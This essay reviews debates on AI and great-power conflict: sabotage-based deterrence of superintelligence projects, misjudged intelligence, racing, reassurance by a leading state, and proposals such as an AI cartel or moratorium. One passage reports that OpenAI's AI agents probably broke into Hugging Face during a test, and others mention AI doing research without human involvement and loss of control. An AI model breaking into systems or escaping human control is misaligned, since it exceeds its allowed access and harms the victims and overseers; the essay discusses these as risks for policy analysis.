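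Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which the third row illustrates. They would direct the threat at especially risky methods, above all what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without human involvement. A state that used safer methods could avoid sabotage and still gain a good deal. They also argue that a threat can be useful even if it fails to deter. A government that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

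The answer depends on whether the rival can tell a recursion from ordinary research. If it can't, it may attack safer projects too, which leaves the developer no reason to prefer them. The protection that Hendrycks and Khoja discuss is also hard to interpret. A government that guards its data centres closely might be planning to dominate the world, or it might fear the sabotage that MAIM's supporters recommend.

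### Could a rival see the danger in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are likely to misjudge each other's progress. A government might miss an important advance and let its rival become dominant, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it.

Needless sabotage could easily be the more common mistake. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is running a truly dangerous project. A government's spies would spot such a project 90 per cent of the time, but in a year without one they would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

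0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%.

Even with spies this good, nearly three in four alarms would be false. An alarm that unreliable might justify more spying, but it would be a terrible reason to bomb a data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They are right that governments would spy on each other and fear the worst even without MAIM. But a policy of attacking dangerous projects makes each false alarm more harmful. The 2003 invasion of Iraq followed a false alarm of this kind, even though inspectors had been in the country.

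Critics also object that no clear line separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", arriving earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line, and think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation by themselves.

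Recursion may be a clear idea but an unclear threshold in practice. Anthropic has estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research. If that estimate rose, an outside government would find it hard to tell when the human supervisors had stopped mattering, and it would have to trust the company's own figure.

Whether rivals could stop a recursion also depends on how fast it runs. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it could take only days or weeks, which would be too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. A government that needed three months to notice a recursion and two more to disrupt it would be far too late if the recursion lasted six weeks, but would have seven months to spare if it lasted a year.

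Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, so an enemy knows roughly what it must not do. But a developer running a slightly more autonomous AI than last month may not realize that a rival would object.

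### What if sabotage only delays a project?

Some sabotage would probably do only temporary damage. A company that loses a training run still has its staff, its chips and most of what it has learned. Suppose a project needs two more years of work, and each successful attack destroys six months of progress. A rival that succeeds twice a year can keep the project from advancing. If it succeeds only once a year, the project will finish in four years instead of two. The developers will also learn from each attack, which should make the next one harder.

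Sabotage might still be worthwhile if a state needs only a delay. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they point out that the two countries are probably only months apart. If so, a six-month delay could bring them level. But a state that is only a few months behind also has less reason to fear domination, and so less reason to sabotage its rival, unless AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might, and that the leader could then quickly pull far ahead.

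The attack on Osirak in 1981 was followed by a secret bomb programme, and the attack on Iran in 2025 by another war, which suggests that using force to delay a rival's programme can have serious consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote between the two campaigns against Iran, when Iran was a more encouraging example than it is now. Iran was also far weaker than the countries attacking it, and had no nuclear weapons.

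### Could sabotage start a war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that a threat to destroy a rival's AI industry would be believable. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker would not need to hit so many, because the most advanced development depends on a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply chain. They are probably right that such an attack could slow down the next big model. But a country that had already trained a dangerous model could copy it to many other places, so the attacker would need to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

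The two governments might also disagree about who started the conflict. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words apply to the state trying to dominate everyone, and that stopping it would be self-defence. Each government could think its own description was obviously true, as is common in crises that escalate.

An attacker that nobody can identify seems less likely to provoke a war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a government from pursuing a project even if it never learns who the saboteur was. Ordinary risks do deter in this way, but the argument fits badly with their idea that early sabotage would communicate rising concern. A failed training run can look like a software bug, and a victim that doesn't know it was attacked, or blames the wrong country,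 won't learn of the attacker's concern.

Mueller looks at the same problem from the defender's side. A state can deter attacks by threatening to punish them, but this works poorly when attacks are covert, because the state may not know whom to punish. It can also protect its projects so well that an attack seems pointless, but a cheap attack may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. If a cyberattack costs 1 and success would be worth 100, for example, any chance of success above 1 per cent is enough to justify it. The defender also has to pay for protection in advance, while the attacker can look for whatever weak point remains.

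The attacker might not be a government either. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Both companies are American, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might not have believed OpenAI's explanation.

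Hidden sabotage could also affect a crisis unrelated to AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its chances, while its opponent would know about the sabotage. Both might then expect to win, which is one of the standard causes of war in Fearon's theory.

### Would the threat slow the race or speed it up?

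A government that expects sabotage has a reason to finish its AI project quickly. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. The most dangerous time would then be when a state had nearly finished. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues wrote that both sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

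Hendrycks and Khoja think a world without MAIM would be worse. They expect it would bring a secret, heavily protected race in which each side knows even less about what the other is doing. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, because a government can show inspectors that its project is harmless. The inspections could later make it possible to enforce an agreement, since few governments would trust a rival's voluntary promise to stop.

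This is the most attractive part of their case, but the argument tends to leave out the risk that inspections would show a rival where the important equipment was and how to damage it. Baruch's plan of 1946 posed the same problem for the Soviet Union. A country would accept that risk more readily if it didn't fear an attack, so the threat of attack under MAIM may give governments a reason to refuse inspections as well as a reason to want them.

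Both sides in this debate want to avoid a preventive war, but they disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants states to protect, disperse and duplicate their projects so that an attack would achieve little, and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry, along with better defences against military uses of a rival's AI.

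Which advice is better depends largely on how AI develops. If progress is gradual, a well-protected rival is much like any other strong competitor, and there is little reason to threaten it. If progress could suddenly leave one country at another's mercy, protecting every project would remove the only quick way to stop the leader without a much larger war. Governments have to choose before they know which is true, because a protected data centre takes years to build.

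Even a government that preferred MAIM might not be able to keep it for long. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A rival would then find a project much harder to detect, and could no longer stop it by disabling a few large data centres.

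## Would one country's lead in AI keep the peace, and what would reassure the others?

If governments can't stop each other's AI projects, one country may end up far ahead. Some American writers think this would be the safest outcome, as long as that country is the United States or an alliance it leads. An early statement of this view is Leopold Aschenbrenner's "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the free world must get it first to survive.

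Aschenbrenner wants a large lead partly so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead when its AI becomes hard to control. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a deal. It would leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy for a coalition of democracies later that year.

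The American government aims to win the AI race. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "America is going to win it". In September 2026, while leading AI executives were urging caution, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. This position omits an important part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could slow down safely.

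In Gilpin's terms, a big enough lead would make a challenger's chance of winning so small that war was pointless. The United States became the only superpower when the Soviet Union collapsed, but it would have to build a lead in AI while China watched, and Katzke and Futerman expect racing to provoke an attack during that period. If China could then catch up within two years, a United States that wanted lasting control might have to stop it by force.

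### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Suppose a country is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make sure it can control its next AI system. It can stop work for six months and still be ahead, but it couldn't if its lead were only three months.

This works for a country only if its own companies aren't racing each other. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. In February 2026 Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic had gone further by dropping its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so a national lead over China gives it little room to slow down unless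 the government makes all the companies do so.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is unwise even for a country that expects to win. They think it would make safety research less effective and nuclear war more likely, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars*. He calls the contest a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone finishes, because we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, it hardly matters who is ahead, though it would matter a great deal if engineers learned to control AGI before anyone built it.

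China, rather than the United States, might take the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba has announced a path towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. If an American lead would keep the peace, would a Chinese lead do so equally well? China's government has promised for decades that it will never seek hegemony. Few people in Washington would stake their country's survival on that promise, and Chinese planners have no better reason to rely on a promise from the United States.

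### How does an American lead look from Beijing?

China officially holds that nobody should have such a lead. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These principles are convenient for a country that is behind and that American export controls have cut off from the best chips, so we can't infer from them how China would behave if it were ahead.

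Some Chinese scholars and scientists worry about the technology itself. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for limits on AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, has argued that hostility between China and the United States makes the risks harder to manage. So people in both countries fear losing control of AI, although Yao and Fu don't decide what China builds.

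Chinese military researchers seem to distinguish little between American companies and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how these researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The study found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. When an American executive boasts about superintelligence to attract investors, Beijing may therefore hear a threat from the American government. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, advises the leading country to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that Washington has much less influence over such talk than the companies do.

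### Is a faster race a safer one?

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives. Governments will know something powerful is coming but won't know how far their rivals have got, so they will assume the worst. Kreps argues that a faster race would shorten this period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of their computing clusters. She also hopes AGI would help prevent crises, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade before anyone ordered one.

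Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies used to test a new model for months before releasing it, but outside testers now often get days or weeks. He also worries about a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. In a flash war, automated military systems would respond to one another so fast that a conflict escalates beyond control before people understand it. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and to set up hotlines, whereas AI could change the military balance in weeks.

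Whether shortening the murky period makes war less likely depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk. If the period lasts 20 years and the risk of war is 1 per cent each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Cutting the period to five years at the same yearly risk reduces the total to about 5 per cent. But if racing raises the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total is back to 18 per cent. Going four times as fast therefore reduces the total risk only if it makes each year less than about four times as dangerous.

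Kreps supports her case with the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, when the superpowers knew little about each other. But ignorance doesn't always make states more aggressive. The American mistake about the date of the first Soviet bomb, for example, removed a reason to attack. Kreps also expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His forecast that AI would be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 was too early, but if he is even roughly right about the rest, little of the murky period is left to shorten.

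Their main disagreement is whether a fast race would also be an open one. Kreps concedes that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. The temptation to hide progress grows as the race gets closer, and so does the temptation to skip tests, so I expect speed and openness to conflict. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, because governments could publish test results and disclose how much computing power they have without going any faster.

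### What made American dominance tolerable after 1945?

Many countries wanted American protection after 1945. The historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation". It helped that the United States needed its allies, that it worked through institutions in which they had a say, and that its main rival soon had nuclear weapons. AI could change each of these conditions.

The United States needed its allies' bases, ports and soldiers to contain the Soviet Union. Today it also needs its allies' help to make AI. Brundage describes a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Those countries have some influence over the United States as long as nobody can replace their companies. That influence would shrink if the United States learned to make the chips at home, and if robots and drones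 took over the work of allied factories and troops.

Mueller suggests that even an international AI project that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if American allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. The allies would need a practical means of doing so, such as holding half the project's chips on their own soil, which would let them shut down much of it. Beijing would have little reason to feel safer if the allies only had seats on an advisory board.

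Shared institutions may be harder to preserve. A country follows rules it dislikes partly because it will need other countries' cooperation later, and Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage might stop caring how others treat it. The leading country's own politics could also change, and Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could undermine liberal democracy. Elections, courts and public debate now make American behaviour easier to predict. Foreign governments would lose some of that predictability if control of a superintelligence gave a president or a company far more power over everyone else.

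Nuclear deterrence is probably the condition most likely to last, at least for Russia and China. The Soviet Union could tolerate American leadership of the West because nobody could safely invade the Soviet Union. For the same reason, China might accept what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls American "subnuclear dominance", but not a "strategic monopoly". Mueller makes the related point that a rival may be reassured if it can punish the leader for misbehaving. An American government that wanted others to accept its lead in AI would therefore have reason to leave Chinese and Russian retaliatory forces alone. Golden Dome, to which the Chinese and Russian governments have both objected, makes that acceptance less likely.

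Restraint by the leading country doesn't always reassure the others. The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb as fast as it could.

### Can a leader prove that it will hold back?

Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. Their aim is to avoid a preventive war, so the United States only has to make war look worse to its rival than waiting, even if some of the rival's fears remain.

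Suppose the rival would lose 100 units of value in a war and 1,000 if it were trampled. It will attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance of each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would then get one, and that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last of these chances to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival waits.

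If the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, lowering the last chance to 30 per cent is no longer enough, because the rival will attack unless that chance falls below 10 per cent. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint could work well when a rival doubts that the United States will get that advantage, but find the hardest case difficult.

Private assurances cost nothing, so they prove little. Patell and Guest compare four ways to make a promise more expensive:

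| Type of cost | Example | Why an aggressive leader might still accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | A public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken | Domination may be worth more than its reputation |
| Sunk cost | A large payment now | It has paid whether or not it attacks later |
| Instalment cost | A payment every year | It owes the money whether or not it attacks |
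| Reducible cost | A deposit that it loses if it attacks | Domination may be worth more than the deposit |

Suppose dominating others would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it has paid a sunk cost of 30, it ends up with 70 if it attacks and minus 30 if it doesn't, so the payment gives it no reason to hold back. If it has instead placed a deposit of 30, which it loses only if it attacks, it gets 70 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it still attacks. A deposit of 120 would deter it, because attacking would then leave it 20 worse off.

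The deposit has to be worth more than domination and keep that value. Patell and Guest warn that sums that look enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. They suggest, speculatively, using things AI can't make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. A more practical deposit would be a large number of AI chips in a foreign country. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An aggressive leading country might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to capture them before the host could destroy them, at the same time as it attacked its rival.

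Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be out of office by the time the United States has the advantage, or may feel differently about using it. Regular diplomacy helps a little by giving rivals fresh evidence of what American leaders want, but they will also look at what the United States does. The killing of Iran's supreme leader will make it harder to persuade other governments that the United States will not threaten their survival.

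For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, let more members of Congress see secret weapons programmes, and give Congress more control over decisions to attack. But a law giving Congress that control could miss AI-run attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. One bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Announcing special rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

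A stronger approach is to make trampling impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that couldn't help with it or would reliably refuse to. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would need to know that no secret data centre held other systems. An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent a material that made them possible, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Making the refusal permanent would be risky too, because people might need to correct the AI's goals later.

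Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that work only in defence, such as a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile only has to track its own location, whereas a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and its owner could try to trick it with a false one. Another idea is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to American military data centres if the United States strikes first. They compare it to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force, so even an automatic penalty may depend on other countries' cooperation.

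In the hardest case, no mechanism can remove the conflict between keeping a decisive advantage and making a credible promise. A promise is credible if somebody can punish the leader for breaking it, but a leader that others can still punish doesn't have a decisive advantage. To be fully believed, the United States would have to give up part of its advantage or never acquire it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the difference between these two options is partly a matter of definition. In practice, their measures would be most useful when a rival is worried but unsure, which is also when the United States would have to sacrifice the least.

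### What are the alternatives?

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if relations between rival states stay stable enough for them to work out how to live with it. Several proposals try to provide that stability without relying on one country's good intentions. Michael Mazarr of RAND calls his "Resilient Equilibrium", and his colleagues David Frelinger and Karl Mueller call theirs "AGI Rideout". The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies, while Roussel and colleagues propose a moratorium on superintelligence.

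| Proposal | What it requires | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Promises not to attack AI projects, good intelligence, rough equality in AI and a society that can absorb shocks | A sudden breakthrough puts one side far ahead |
| AGI Rideout | A robust AI industry and quick answers to a rival's new weapons | The answers come too late, or companies won't pay for the protection |
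| AI cartel | Common standards that make military AI easy to recognise | Members hide military AI in civilian systems |
| Moratorium | Both sides fear losing control more than they want to win | One side disagrees, or cheats |

Mazarr expects AI to cause a long series of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases and attacks on power grids, rather than one sudden shift in power. Resilience helps with these dangers, but threatening a rival's data centres doesn't. He also wants each country to keep the ability to retaliate, as in the Cold War, if it suffers an AI-enabled attack. The weak point is his requirement that the United States avoid falling decisively behind, because if both governments feel safe only when they are slightly ahead, they will still be racing. Mazarr accepts that his conclusions could change if there is a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence.

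Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This is attractive because it doesn't depend on predicting the technology correctly. Most resilience measures also don't threaten anyone, as Mueller notes in his Perry World House chapter, and neither does getting better at identifying who carried out an attack. But enough protection can become threatening, because a country that could survive any retaliation would have less reason to fear starting a war. This is the old objection to missile defence.

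### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear power. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces. To check what an AI model is for, they might have to see its code, its training data and how the government uses it, which could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to work would expose too much.

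They would therefore leave AI itself alone and try to keep AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian technology. Governments have made weapons easier to distinguish before, often for other reasons. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets were similar. The superpowers then put their missiles in hardened silos to help them survive an attack, but kept launching space rockets from open pads, which made the two much easier to tell apart. For AI, the cartel might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or stay off civilian networks. Companies would have a reason to join if membership brought government contracts and access to rich markets.

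Vaynman and Volpe don't think the United States could impose such rules alone. AI is too widespread, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite American controls on chips. They also think an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many important companies and governments.

The cartel's biggest problem is that a government could cheat by leaving the watermark off a system and calling it civilian. Special hardware might be harder to fake, but an enemy could also use it to identify targets. Countries outside the cartel might see it as a club for protecting its members' profits, and China already accuses the West of creating such a club in its official policy. The plan also assumes that the leading powers will stay close in capability, so it offers little protection against a country that has pulled far ahead and no longer wants to follow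 the rules.

### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a country wouldn't always gain by continuing AI development while the other stopped, contrary to a common objection to a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts both states. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the simplest version, losing safely is worth 0.

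Using their formulas, we can work out how bad the disaster would have to be, compared with the value of winning safely, before a state would choose to pause:

| Situation | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Two equal states, more doubt about who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Two equal states, the loser gets 0.3 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
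| A leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| The state behind it | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Suppose both states think the disaster would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If they are evenly matched, each will pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If one has a clear lead, it will pause whatever the other does, but the state behind will race even if the leader pauses, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". This is a serious problem for the idea that an American lead would make the transition safer, since the lead could make America more careful but China less careful.

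If both states think the disaster would be 20 times as bad, they pause in every row of the table. People who expect uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction would choose a much higher number. But the model may make pausing look better than it is. In it, two states that pause still end up with a winner and a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might last for decades without anyone learning how to build safe superintelligence, and one side might cheat. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state knows who is ahead and makes only one choice, and they leave out domestic politics.

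The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park the same year as signs that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. The trend since then is less clear. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and now promises not to slow AI development. Public opinion is more favourable to caution. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for a prohibition, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it.

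### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States and China have begun to set up talks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", whereas China said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The two governments planned another exchange by November but announced no limit on what either country may build.

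The incident channel could still be useful. Brundage notes that the superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, as OpenAI's agents probably broke into Hugging Face, Washington could explain what had happened within hours. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. Brundage suggests steps that would make such explanations more credible, including joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major new models. None of these would require either country to stop racing.
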